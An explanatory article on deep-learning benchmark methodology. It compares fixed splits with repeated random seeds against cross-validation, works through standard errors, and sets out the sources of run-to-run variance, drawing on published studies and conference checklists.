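# Fixed Data Splits with Repeated Random Seeds versus Cross-Validation in Deep-Learning Benchmarks

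## What are fixed splits, random seeds and cross-validation, and what does each measure?

A machine-learning benchmark consists of a dataset, a task and a scoring rule that researchers share so that they can compare their methods. The dataset might hold photographs labelled with the objects they show, and the score might be accuracy, the share of photographs that a program labels correctly. A program that memorised its examples would score well on those and badly on new ones, so researchers keep some examples back for scoring. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls this division of the data the "one simple trick" that the field depends on.

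Deep-learning researchers usually split the data once, train several times on that split and average the scores. In classical machine learning, researchers split the same data many times, train at least once on each split and average those scores, so their average measures something different.

### Training, validation and test data

A researcher with 1,000 labelled photographs might put 700 in a training set, 100 in a validation set and 200 in a test set. The training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network fits the training set. The researcher uses the validation set for decisions that training leaves open, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) or when to stop, and the test set only for the final score. Without a separate validation set, a researcher who kept changing the code after looking at the test score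 would in effect be tuning on the test data. Fleuret warns against this "at all costs" in *Proper evaluation protocols*, a set of course slides on deep learning.

A fixed split is a single division of the data that everyone reuses. Competition organisers often publish one. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, give the example of a 2003 competition on finding names in text, whose data and split researchers were still using fifteen years later. With a fixed split, researchers can compare a new method's score with published ones without running the older methods again.

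Training a neural network also involves chance. Computers generate random numbers from a starting integer, the random seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In deep learning, that sequence determines the initial weights, the order of the training examples and how augmentation alters them, for instance by flipping or cropping a photograph. It also determines which parts of the network dropout, a technique to limit memorising, switches off at each step. A new seed therefore gives a different trained model from the same data and recipe. Fleuret trained a network 100 times with different random weights on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The error rate was 0.82% in the best run, 1.0% in the median run and 1.3% in the worst.

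With a fixed split and repeated random seeds, the researcher trains on the same 700 photographs perhaps five times, uses the same 100 to make choices, scores each trained model on the same 200, and averages the five scores.

A seed can control how a program shuffles data before splitting it, as well as the randomness in training. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict from tables of data, sets the shuffling seed to 42 so that every user gets the same split. An "average over five seeds" can therefore mean five training runs on one split or one run on each of five splits, and a reader has to check the experiment's description to find out which.

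### Cross-validation and repeated random splitting

In k-fold cross-validation with k = 5, the researcher randomly divides the 1,000 photographs into five folds of 200. The first run trains on folds two to five and tests on fold one. The second run trains on every fold except fold two and tests on fold two, and so on. After five runs, each photograph has been used once for testing and four times for training, and the average of the five scores is the cross-validation estimate. If the method needs validation data, the researcher sets aside some of each run's 800 training photographs.

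*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) traces the k-fold design to a 1975 paper by the statistician Seymour Geisser, who offered it as an alternative to leaving out one item at a time that takes less computation. With 1,000 photographs, leaving out one at a time would take 1,000 training runs.

Repeated random splitting, also called Monte Carlo cross-validation, draws a new random test set each round instead of using folds. The researcher shuffles all 1,000 photographs, sets 200 aside for testing, trains on the other 800 and records the score, then reshuffles all 1,000 and repeats. How often each photograph is tested is random. After five rounds, about 330 of the 1,000 will never have been tested (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), while others will have been tested two or three times. The advantage is that the researcher can stop after any number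 of rounds, as *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) points out, whereas five-fold cross-validation takes exactly five runs, each with a 20% test set.

*Empirical Results for Adjusting Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (2025), a study of neural networks that imitate audio effects, used two datasets of 16 items each. It divided each dataset into 8 training, 4 validation and 4 test items and repeated the division ten times, so each item appeared in the test set 2.5 times on average.

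One formula covers all these designs. Arlot and Celisse call the score from a single division a hold-out estimate, and define cross-validation as the average of the hold-out estimates from B divisions:

$$\text{cross-validation estimate} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\text{(hold-out estimate on division } j)$$

The variants differ only in how the researcher picks the B divisions. Training five times on one fixed split leaves B at 1, because every run uses the same division.

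### The trained model and the learning procedure

"This method reaches 95%" can refer to either of two quantities. The first is how often one trained model, with a particular set of weights, will be right on new data. The second is how good a learning procedure's models are on average, over the training sets and seeds it might receive, where the procedure is the whole recipe that turns data into a trained model.

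Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, used two products to illustrate the difference between evaluating a trained classifier and evaluating a learning procedure. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and ships it in the instrument, so the company needs to know how accurate that classifier is. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter that learns from each user's mail ships the learning procedure. Each customer ends up with a different filter, so the company needs to know how well the procedure works across customers.

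Eve and colleagues write both questions as expectations, that is, as averages over everything that chance could have made different. Let $X$ be an input, $Y$ its correct answer and $g$ a trained model. The loss $\ell(g(X),Y)$ is 0 if the model answers correctly and 1 if it does not. The risk of the trained model is its average loss over the whole population of possible examples:

$$R^*(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\big[\ell(g(X),Y)\big]$$

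With this loss, the risk is simply the model's true error rate. Now let $F$ be a learning procedure that takes a training set $D$ of $n$ examples and a random seed $\xi$, and returns the trained model $F(D,\xi)$. The risk of the procedure is

$$R^*_n(F)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[R^*(F(D,\xi))\big]\Big]$$

The inner average is over seeds, and the outer average is over fresh training sets of the same size. Suppose a procedure produces models whose true error rates range from 4% to 6% and average 5%. If a company deploys a model with a true error rate of 4%, the answer to the first question is 4% and the answer to the second is still 5%.

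The recipe $F$ includes more than the training step. Eve and colleagues count tuning, early stopping and the choice among saved versions of a model as part of it, provided that these use only $D$ and never the test data. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, likewise include the hyperparameter search in the pipeline they evaluate, because a different search could have produced different settings and a different score.

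Researchers who propose a new method are asking about the procedure. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, explain that someone who demonstrates a new algorithm on a real dataset implicitly claims that it will also do better on other data, where nobody will use the weights from the demonstration. Yet people often support this claim with one trained model's score on held-out data, which measures that model rather than the procedure. Reimers and Gurevych give an example from a well-known paper, in which one trained model's victory in the 2013 ImageNet image-recognition competition was the basis for calling its method the "year's best approach".

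Cross-validation comes closer to answering the second question, since each fold trains a different model and the researcher usually keeps none of them. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a straight-line relationship, the cross-validation estimate is closer on average to the mean error of models from many training sets than to the error of the model fitted to the data at hand. The proof covers only linear models, so it is a guide to how cross-validation behaves for neural networks but doesn't guarantee it.

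Each cross-validation run also trains on a little less than the full dataset. With five folds of 200 photographs, each run trains on 800 of the 1,000. Younes (2024) notes in *Introduction to Machine Learning* that cross-validation therefore typically overstates the error the same procedure would make if trained on all 1,000, because more data generally help.

Training with several seeds on a fixed split gives a quantity between the two. The results are averaged over seeds, as in the inner expectation of the second formula, but the training set $D$ stays the same and a single finite test set is used in place of the population. The average estimates how well the procedure does when trained on $D$, as measured on these test items.

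### What each design varies

Dietterich listed four sources of random variation in a comparison of learning algorithms: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm, and wrong labels. Wrong labels limit how low the measured error rate can go under any design, because even a perfect model would disagree with a mislabelled test item. The designs differ in how they handle the other three sources.

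| Design | Randomness inside training | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run on a fixed split | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Several seeds on a fixed split | varies | fixed | fixed |
| k-fold cross-validation | usually varies | varies | varies, each item tested once |
| Repeated random splitting | usually varies | varies | varies, items can recur |

The "usually" is there because some programs reset the seed before every fold, and each run then starts from the same initial weights.

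The training data also vary less than they might seem to. Any two of the five training sets in the example share 600 of their 800 photographs, and all the data come from the same 1,000. The five scores are therefore correlated. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. An average of correlated scores is less certain than an average of the same number of independent scores.

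A researcher can combine the designs. *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026), which predicts how similar two mixtures of smells are, trained a tree-based method with five seeds on the same five folds. It did this for each of two ways of describing the mixtures, giving 25 scores per description. Which description scored higher changed from seed to seed, and the averages were nearly equal, with correlations between predicted and measured similarity of 0.7877 and 0.7879. The paper warns against treating the 25 scores as 25 independent datasets. There were only five divisions of the data, and the extra seeds measured the effect of training randomness on those five.

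### The standard error of an accuracy score

Even a trained model with no randomness left in it has an uncertain score, because a different set of test items would have given a slightly different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is the standard deviation an estimate would have across many repetitions of the whole experiment.

For accuracy the calculation is short. Suppose the model has a true accuracy $p$, and the $n$ test items are independent draws from the population. Each answer is then a coin flip that comes up "correct" with probability $p$, and the variance of one such flip is $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent flips divides the variance by $n$, and the square root gives the standard error, a formula that Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, sets out in detail:

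$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true $p$ is unknown, so the measured accuracy takes its place. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true value. For large test sets, it extends roughly 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score.

| Measured accuracy | Test items | Standard error (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
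|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 0.97 | 93.1–96.9% |
| 95% | 10,000 | 0.22 | 94.6–95.4% |
| 80% | 50,000 | 0.18 | 79.6–80.4% |

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the formula agreed reasonably well with the spread they saw when they resampled the data in three classification tasks. They add that if a model's errors on different items are correlated, the true spread is wider than the formula gives.

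The approximate interval is unreliable on very small test sets. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), which re-examines programs that classify autism from brain scans, discusses an accuracy of 95.0% on 60 people, which is consistent with 57 correct answers. The standard error is 2.8 points, and adding 1.96 standard errors to 95% gives more than 100%. The paper instead uses the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, and gets 86.3% to 98.3%. One more mistake would have lowered the accuracy to 93.3%.

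All these figures describe one trained model and how much its result depends on the chance selection of test items. They don't measure how much the result would vary if the researcher trained again. The spread between seeds measures that variation, but not the effect of the test items. *Localization of Candidate Kikuchi Regions in RHEED Images* (2026), a study of electron-diffraction images, uses the standard deviation across seeds to measure training variability and resamples the test images to measure how much the results depend on them.

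Many papers print a "±" after the score with no explanation of what it refers to. If five runs with different seeds on one split average 95% accuracy on a test set of 10,000 items, with a standard deviation of 0.30 points, an author could correctly print any of three values. These are ±0.30, the standard deviation across seeds; ±0.13, the standard error of the average due to seed variation (0.30 divided by the square root of 5); and ±0.22, the standard error due to the limited size of the test set.

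## Why do deep-learning papers use one fixed split and several seeds?

Researchers keep the data split fixed and repeat the training with different random seeds. The usual explanations are limited computing resources, large test sets, comparability with earlier papers, splits that serve a special purpose, and the randomness of training. Most of these reasons justify either the fixed split or the repeated training, but not both.

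### Official splits and large test sets

Researchers were reusing splits well before the deep-learning boom. The Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words of *Wall Street Journal* text with hand-marked grammar, came out in the early 1990s in 25 numbered sections. People who built parsers, programs that work out the structure of a sentence, settled on sections 2 to 21 for training and section 23 for testing, while those who built part-of-speech taggers settled on different sections. Both "official" splits were conventions that developed among users, whereas later image datasets came with a split.

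| Dataset | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (parsing) | 39,832 sentences | 1,700 | 2,416 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 images | none supplied | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 50,000 images | none supplied | 10,000 |
| ImageNet (2012 competition, 1,000 classes) | 1,281,167 images | 50,000 | 100,000, labels withheld |

Researchers using MNIST and CIFAR-10 set aside some of the training images for validation, often 5,000 for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet organisers withheld the test labels, so most papers report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, which have in effect become the test set.

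Test sets of this size remove much of the reason for cross-validation. If a method scores 95% on the 200 test photographs from the earlier example, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. Five-fold cross-validation would test on all 1,000 photographs and reduce it to about 0.7, ignoring the correlation between folds. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the standard error at the same accuracy is 0.22 points. Six-fold cross-validation over all 60,000 images, which keeps each training set at 50,000, would reduce it to about 0.09. This is a reduction of only 0.13 points, compared with 0.8 for the photographs, and it requires six times as many training runs. Buturović (2026) observes in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* that cross-validation has a reputation for requiring too much computation and being unnecessary on large image datasets.

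Whether 0.22 points is small depends on the differences researchers want to detect. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the variation they measured was about as large as the improvements published in successive papers on the same tasks. On CIFAR-10, a 0.1-point improvement is a net gain of ten correct images out of 10,000. So the argument from large test sets works for gaps of a point or more, but much less well for the small gaps between leading methods on a mature benchmark.

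### Quoting scores and hiding labels

A public split also lets researchers quote results from other papers. Potts (2019), in a notebook for a Stanford course on language understanding, explains that without a predefined split, a sound comparison with earlier work requires rerunning the earlier models on the new splits. With a fixed test set, researchers evaluate every system on the same examples. Potts calls this generally good, but adds that a test set can have unusual properties that distort progress on the task.

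Quoting published scores can save many training runs. If a researcher tunes a method with 200 runs and then trains it five times, that is 205 runs. Doing the same for four older methods adds 820, while quoting their published scores adds none. It is less clear how often researchers save runs this way. Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020), in *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, asked authors at two leading machine-learning conferences how they ran their experiments. According to Varoquaux's short summary of the results, most papers had tuned their baselines, the older methods used for comparison, and typically had about four of them. Many authors were evidently rerunning the older methods.

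Bouthillier and colleagues accept that learning algorithms should be compared on common ground, but they argue that this ground is the population the data came from, and that one test set is only a noisy sample of it. Comparability doesn't strictly require a single split either. A dataset's creators could publish five folds as easily as one split, and later papers could quote the average score over those folds. Each score would take at least five training runs, and a paper that uses five seeds already does five.

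Hidden test labels are a stronger reason to use a fixed split. K-fold cross-validation trains on every example in some of the runs, so the researcher must have all the labels. Organisers who want to keep the test labels secret have to set aside one fixed test set. The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), a collection of datasets made of networks such as molecules or citation links, has a large-scale competition that works roughly this way. Entrants may use the training and validation sets however they like, including training on the validation data, but they may use the test data only to produce predictions for submission.

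### Splits made on purpose

In some datasets, the split helps define the task. OGB's *Rules for the Experimental Protocol* describes a dataset in which the task is to predict which authors will collaborate in a given year from all their past collaborations. Splitting the collaborations at random would let the model train on later years and be tested on earlier ones, which is a different and probably easier task.

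WILDS, a benchmark that tests models under conditions that differ from those in training, has ten datasets, most with splits of this kind. One contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. The training set covers 243 of the cameras, and the test photographs come from others, because ecologists want a model that also works on cameras they install later. The cameras take photographs in short bursts, so a random split would put nearly identical frames in both the training and test sets.

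The split can affect the score a lot. On the camera-trap data, the benchmark's standard model reached a macro F1 score (an accuracy measure that gives every species equal weight) of 47.0 on unseen photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from new cameras. In another WILDS dataset, the task is to predict the biological activity of molecules, and the official split keeps molecules with the same core structure together. The model's average precision was 34.4 on a random split and 27.2 on the official split. The standard deviations between runs were below 1 point in both cases, so seed variation can't explain the gap.

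This argument rules out shuffling individual examples, but a researcher can still cross-validate by group, leaving out a different set of cameras or hospitals each time. Potts points to a standard software tool for building such folds. Buturović cross-validated on skin photographs this way, keeping all images of one lesion in the same fold. WILDS itself uses five-fold cross-validation for one dataset, which estimates poverty from satellite images and tests on places outside the training data. Splits by date are more restrictive because the test period can move forward from one round to the next but can't come before the training data if the purpose is to test on later data.

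### What tuning costs

The most common explanation is that cross-validation takes too much compute, most of it for tuning. Suppose a researcher tries 200 settings of the learning rate and other hyperparameters, with one training run for each. The table shows how many runs different designs need. The last column assumes 7 hours per run, the approximate time WILDS's *Get started* page gives for training and evaluating the standard camera-trap model on one Nvidia V100 processor.

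| Design | Calculation | Training runs | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune once, then 5 seeds on the same split | 200 + 5 | 205 | 60 days |
| Tune once, then 1 run on each of 5 new splits | 200 + 5 | 205 | 60 days |
| Tune again in each of 5 outer folds, on one validation split | 5 × (200 + 1) | 1,005 | 293 days |
| Nested 5×5 cross-validation | 5 × (5 × 200 + 1) | 5,005 | 4 years |

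The nested design runs five-fold cross-validation on each of the five outer training parts for each of the 200 settings. The extra run in each outer fold trains the final model with the best setting.

Using fewer trials lowers both totals but hardly changes the ratio between them. Most papers in the survey of conference authors used fewer than 50 runs for tuning. With 50 trials, tuning once and training with five seeds takes 55 runs, while nested cross-validation takes 1,255.

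Potts makes a similar calculation for students. Three hyperparameters with 5, 10 and 2 possible values give 100 combinations. Five-fold cross-validation turns these into 500 training runs, and repeating everything on ten random train/test splits makes 5,000. Potts considers this untenable as a rule for the whole field, because it would put complex models on large datasets at a disadvantage and only "the very wealthy" could take part. Bouthillier and colleagues found that an estimate from 100 runs took 1,070 hours of computing time when they tuned the hyperparameters again for every run, and 21 hours when they tuned once and reused the settings.

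Compute is much less of an obstacle to cross-validation on small datasets. Buturović compared cross-validation with two less compute-intensive ways of tuning image classifiers, using networks pretrained on ImageNet and training pools of 100 to 10,000 images. The numbers of trials, folds and repetitions in the paper imply about 115,000 training runs, which one desktop computer with a single graphics processor finished in several weeks.

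The first two rows of the table have the same total. Saving compute therefore explains why researchers tune once, but not why they do all the repeated runs on the same split. Once the settings are fixed, a run on a new split takes as much compute as a run with a new seed. Bouthillier and colleagues also make this point and recommend changing the split along with the seed, because this adds information without extra compute.

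Tuning on one split and then reshuffling all the data is less rigorous, because some of the examples that guided the tuning will end up in later test sets, and the scores may come out slightly too high. Potts thinks it is justified to reuse settings from one split on the others if the splits are very similar. A researcher can avoid the problem by keeping the official test set apart and reshuffling only the training and validation data, but then the test data no longer vary.

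### Seeds as the affordable repetition

Researchers began to repeat runs because single runs had proved unreliable. On some datasets, results vary far more than they did among Fleuret's 100 networks on MNIST. WILDS advises against developing a method on Camelyon17 alone, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, because test scores there tend to vary greatly with the seed. Over ten runs, the standard model averaged 70.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. With that much variation, a researcher who trained two methods once each could easily rank them in the wrong order.

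Doing five final runs instead of one raises the total in the example above from 201 to 205, or about 2%. Changing the seed also requires no new code for splitting the data, and it works with hidden test labels and with splits by camera or date. Seeds are therefore the easiest thing to vary for a researcher who has a fixed public split and wants some measure of variation.

Benchmark organisers then wrote this into their rules. OGB's *Leaderboards* page requires entrants to report the average and standard deviation over 10 random seeds on the official split. Entrants can use seeds 0 to 9 or leave the seed unset. OGB strongly discourages tuning the seeds, because reporting the best ten of a hundred would inflate the average. It requires only 3 seeds for a citation network of more than 100 million papers, so the number of repetitions depends on how much computation each run takes. The WILDS baselines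 are averages over 3 runs on most datasets, 5 on a dataset of online comments and 10 on Camelyon17. The *Submission guidelines* for MillionTrees, a benchmark on finding trees in aerial images, require at least 3 seeds.

A rule like this makes the scores on a leaderboard easier to interpret, though the ranking can still be a matter of luck. On one of the molecule leaderboards that OGB maintains, an entry from March 2026 is first with 0.8476 ± 0.0002, and one from February 2024 is second with 0.8475 ± 0.0003. The score is the ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one. If both figures after the ± are standard deviations over 10 seeds, as the rules require, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

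$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0002^2}{10}+\frac{0.0003^2}{10}}\approx 0.00011$$

The gap of 0.0001 is slightly smaller than that, so seed variation alone could explain the ranking, even without considering the choice of test molecules.

### How often authors repeat runs, and what conferences require

The best data on actual practice come from Bouthillier and Varoquaux's survey of NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020 authors, which is now several years old. Studies typically reported four results per model and task to show variation, and about half of them used a different random seed for each experiment. Varoquaux attributes the small numbers to the amount of computing modern models need, and warns that so few results limit the power to detect real differences. The survey's response rates were 35.6% for NeurIPS and 48.6% for ICLR, and authors who did not reply may well repeat runs less often than those who did.

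More recent evidence is thinner. *Empirical Results for Adjusting Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, the 2025 study of audio effects, states that most studies train a deep network once on a single split because training is expensive, but it gives no count to support this. The claim also fits poorly with the survey's four results per model, although habits may differ between audio research and the large machine-learning conferences.

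Conferences have pushed authors towards repetition through checklists. McGill University's *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) included an item on the details of the training, validation and test splits. NeurIPS introduced its own checklist in 2021 and named a reproducibility checklist for machine learning as one of its models. Its only question on variation was whether papers reported error bars, for example across repeated runs with different random seeds. ICML, another large conference, was asking the same question in 2024. Because the question gives seeds as its example and doesn't mention splits, an author with five seeds and one split could answer "yes". ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, for a 2021 conference on language processing, covered the exact number of training runs, summary statistics such as the mean and variance, and the details of the splits.

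In *Standard error of what now*, the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025) calls the 2021 version of the NeurIPS question "not the worst question in the world", since it is useful to know whether a result is stable or varies wildly from run to run. Recht objects to the "statistics creep" that began in 2023, when NeurIPS added a phrase about statistical significance.

The 2026 NeurIPS guidelines are much more detailed. NeurIPS now asks whether a paper reports error bars that are "suitably and correctly defined", or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Authors should say which sources of variation the error bars cover, such as the train/test split, the initialisation, the random drawing of a parameter or the overall run. They should also explain how they calculated the bars, state their assumptions and say whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.

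The NeurIPS checklist does not require more than one split. An author who trains five times on the official split can answer "yes" to the question about error bars, as long as the paper explains that they reflect only the seeds. NeurIPS rejects papers that leave out the checklist, but a "no" is generally not a reason for rejection. The 2022 and 2026 guidelines both give the amount of computing needed for error bars as an example of an acceptable reason for answering "no".

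## What makes a score change between training runs, and by how much?

NeurIPS asks authors in its guidelines to state which sources of variation their error bars cover. Eight sources matter in most experiments. Random seeds control four of them, all within training, and the other four come from hardware and software, the data, and tuning.

| Source | What changes | How a researcher can hold it constant |
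|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The point where training starts | Fix the seed |
| Order of examples | Which examples the program processes together | Fix the seed |
| Augmentation | How the program flips, crops or alters each example | Fix the seed |
| Dropout | Which parts of the network are off at each step | Fix the seed |
| Hardware and libraries | Rounding errors and the algorithm behind each operation | Use the same machine and software in a slower, deterministic mode |
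| Training data | The examples the model learns from | Fix the split |
| Test data | The examples in the final score | Fix the split |
| Hyperparameter search | The settings the search tries and the one it picks | Reuse one set of settings |

### How each source acts

A network's weights can't all start at the same value, because identical units would receive identical updates and keep computing the same thing. The program therefore draws them at random, and different starting weights can lead to different final weights. It then updates the weights after each small batch of examples, and usually reshuffles the examples before every epoch (one pass through the training set). A new order puts different examples together in each batch, which changes the updates. Random augmentation and dropout also change the updates.

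Fixing the seed doesn't always make two runs identical. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes three reasons. First, parallel processes that prepare the data may finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the examples. Second, Nvidia's cuDNN library times several algorithms for an operation and keeps the fastest, which can differ from run to run. Third, the threads of a graphics processor add numbers in no fixed order, and the order can change the sum because the processor rounds every intermediate result. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 disappears in rounding, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

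Of 901 researchers and practitioners surveyed by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% were unaware or unsure that libraries and hardware cause any variation. Deterministic settings exist, but *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports a slowdown of about 15% with cuDNN. These settings also don't guarantee identical results across machines. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different graphics processors and from different versions of PyTorch, a common deep-learning library, so they kept each task on one kind of computer.

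Chance also enters through the data, because another sample of training photographs would have taught the network slightly different things.

Hyperparameter tuning also makes scores vary. Random search picks candidate settings at random, and Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next candidate, has random elements too. Grid search tries every combination on a fixed list, but the list depends on the step size someone chose, such as 2 or 10. All three methods then choose the setting with the best validation score, and that score is noisy.

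### Why tiny differences grow

Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would make two runs differ. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 twice, with every source of randomness fixed. In the second run they changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

The two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three (41.27% against 30.85%). They ended at 90.0% and 90.12%, but with different weights.

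The gap grows because each update depends on the current weights. Two networks with slightly different weights get slightly different updates, and their next updates can differ by more. If a difference of 0.0000000005 doubled every ten steps, it would reach about 0.5 after 300 steps, or roughly three epochs in this experiment. The real rate varies during training, but this example shows how quickly a rounding error can become a large difference.

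Summers and Dinneen then repeated the one-bit change with a different weight each time. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points, compared with 0.26 when they varied every source of variation at once. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images in the first case and 10.7% in the second. Two runs can therefore disagree on about a tenth of the images and still have nearly the same accuracy.

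Linear models, by contrast, stayed close together throughout training after a one-bit change and gave identical answers on the test set. Their loss, the quantity that training minimises, is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Adding a single hidden layer raised the standard deviation of accuracy to 0.28 points. The instability therefore comes from training networks of more than one layer, and any change to the weights, however small, will set it off.

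Variation can also arise later in training. In another experiment, Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let one source of randomness vary. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when that source varied from the beginning.

### How the sources compare

Summers and Dinneen compared sources within training and left the data alone. Bouthillier and colleagues covered the data and tuning as well, in an experiment that used about eight years of computing time on graphics processors. They chose five tasks:

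- classifying CIFAR-10 photographs;
- marking out the objects in photographs;
- judging whether a film review is positive;
- judging whether one piece of text implies another;
- predicting how strongly fragments of protein bind to a molecule of the immune system.

They used convolutional networks for the two image tasks, the pretrained language model BERT for the two text tasks, and a small network with one hidden layer for the protein task. For each source of variation, they trained 200 times, changing only that source's seed each time and keeping the hyperparameters fixed.

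To vary the data, they used the out-of-bootstrap method. It draws a training set at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all, and tests on examples that the draw left out. For CIFAR-10, they pooled all 60,000 images and drew 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing in each round.

Resampling the data caused the most variance. Weight initialization generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples. These are variances, so the difference in standard deviation is smaller. If resampling gives a standard deviation of 0.30 points, a source with half the variance gives 0.21 points. For the text tasks, the figure for initialization is also low because Bouthillier and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained BERT and redrew only the final classifier's weights.

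They tested hyperparameter tuning separately, using random search, Bayesian optimization and a grid search whose range they shifted slightly each time. For each method they ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials, with all other sources of variance fixed. On average, the searches caused about as much variance as initialization. The spread between searches usually stabilized before 50 trials, so searching the same settings for longer would probably not have made the results more consistent.

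Bouthillier and colleagues' out-of-bootstrap runs changed the training and test data together, so it isn't obvious which change caused the variation in scores. The best evidence is that in the classification tasks, the spread from resampling was close to the binomial standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which takes no account of changes in the training data. The researchers conclude that the limited size of the test set explains most of the variance from data sampling.

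Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, also found that changing the split affected scores more than changing the seed. They used four tabular datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, and trained each model with 50 seeds on one split, then with one seed on 50 random splits. For neural networks, the gap between the best and worst scores was 1.9 to 3.4 times as large across splits as across seeds. For random forests, which average many decision trees, it was about nine times as large on the house-price data, mainly because the seed had so little effect.

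Changing the split can matter more than changing the seed even when the dataset is large. One of the four datasets contained a million mortgages, and changing the split had about twice the effect of changing the seed. Only 1% of the loans were in trouble, so a test set of 200,000 contained about 2,000 of the cases the model was supposed to find.

### Why the parts do not add up

It is tempting to add the variances from the separate experiments to get a total. Bouthillier and colleagues warn against this because the sources are not independent. Suppose a score depends on two sources, A and B. Its total variance has three parts:

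$$V_{\text{total}} = V_A + V_B + V_{AB}$$

$V_A$ and $V_B$ are the effects each source has whatever the value of the other, and $V_{AB}$ is the effect of particular combinations, such as initial weights that do well only with a certain order of examples. On average, varying A with B fixed measures $V_A + V_{AB}$, and varying B with A fixed measures $V_B + V_{AB}$. Adding the two results counts $V_{AB}$ twice, and the overcounting gets worse with more sources.

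The 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 is a good example:

| Source that varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 |
| Order of examples | 0.25 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 |
| cuDNN | 0.22 |
| Sum of the four variances, as a standard deviation | 0.47 |
| All four together, as Summers and Dinneen measured them | 0.26 |

Any one source is enough to send training to an unpredictable end point, and a second source then has little left to add.

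An extra source of randomness can reduce the spread of scores. Raste and colleagues trained a second version of their neural networks without dropout or shuffling, so that only the initial weights varied. On all four datasets, the middle half of the scores was more spread out than with the usual training. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) compared removing augmentation with removing 80% of the training images, each of which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 87.5%. The variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation. Jordan doesn't know why augmentation has this effect.

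Researchers have also disagreed about which source of variation within training matters most. Jordan lists some earlier studies that found the initial weights mattered more than the order of examples, and others that found the opposite. Jordan also repeated Summers and Dinneen's experiment and confirmed that tiny initial differences are enough to change the score, but found that the result depends on how long training lasts.

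### How far apart two runs can be

Pham and colleagues trained six image networks 16 times each with ordinary settings, and repeated this for many combinations of software versions. The smallest network, LeNet1, which has about 7,200 weights, scored between 87.8% and 98.6% on handwritten digits. One of its runs failed to recognize one of the ten digits, which alone lowers accuracy by about ten points. Four of the 16 runs of a larger network, LeNet5, learned almost nothing and scored below 20%, while the best reached 99.0%.

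They then fixed all the seeds, so only the libraries and hardware could cause variation. A much larger network still scored between 77.3% and 80.2% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The standard deviation was 0.7 points, compared with 0.8 when the seeds varied. The 2.9-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was the largest for this network in any software version they tried, and equals about 73 of the 2,500 images in their test set.

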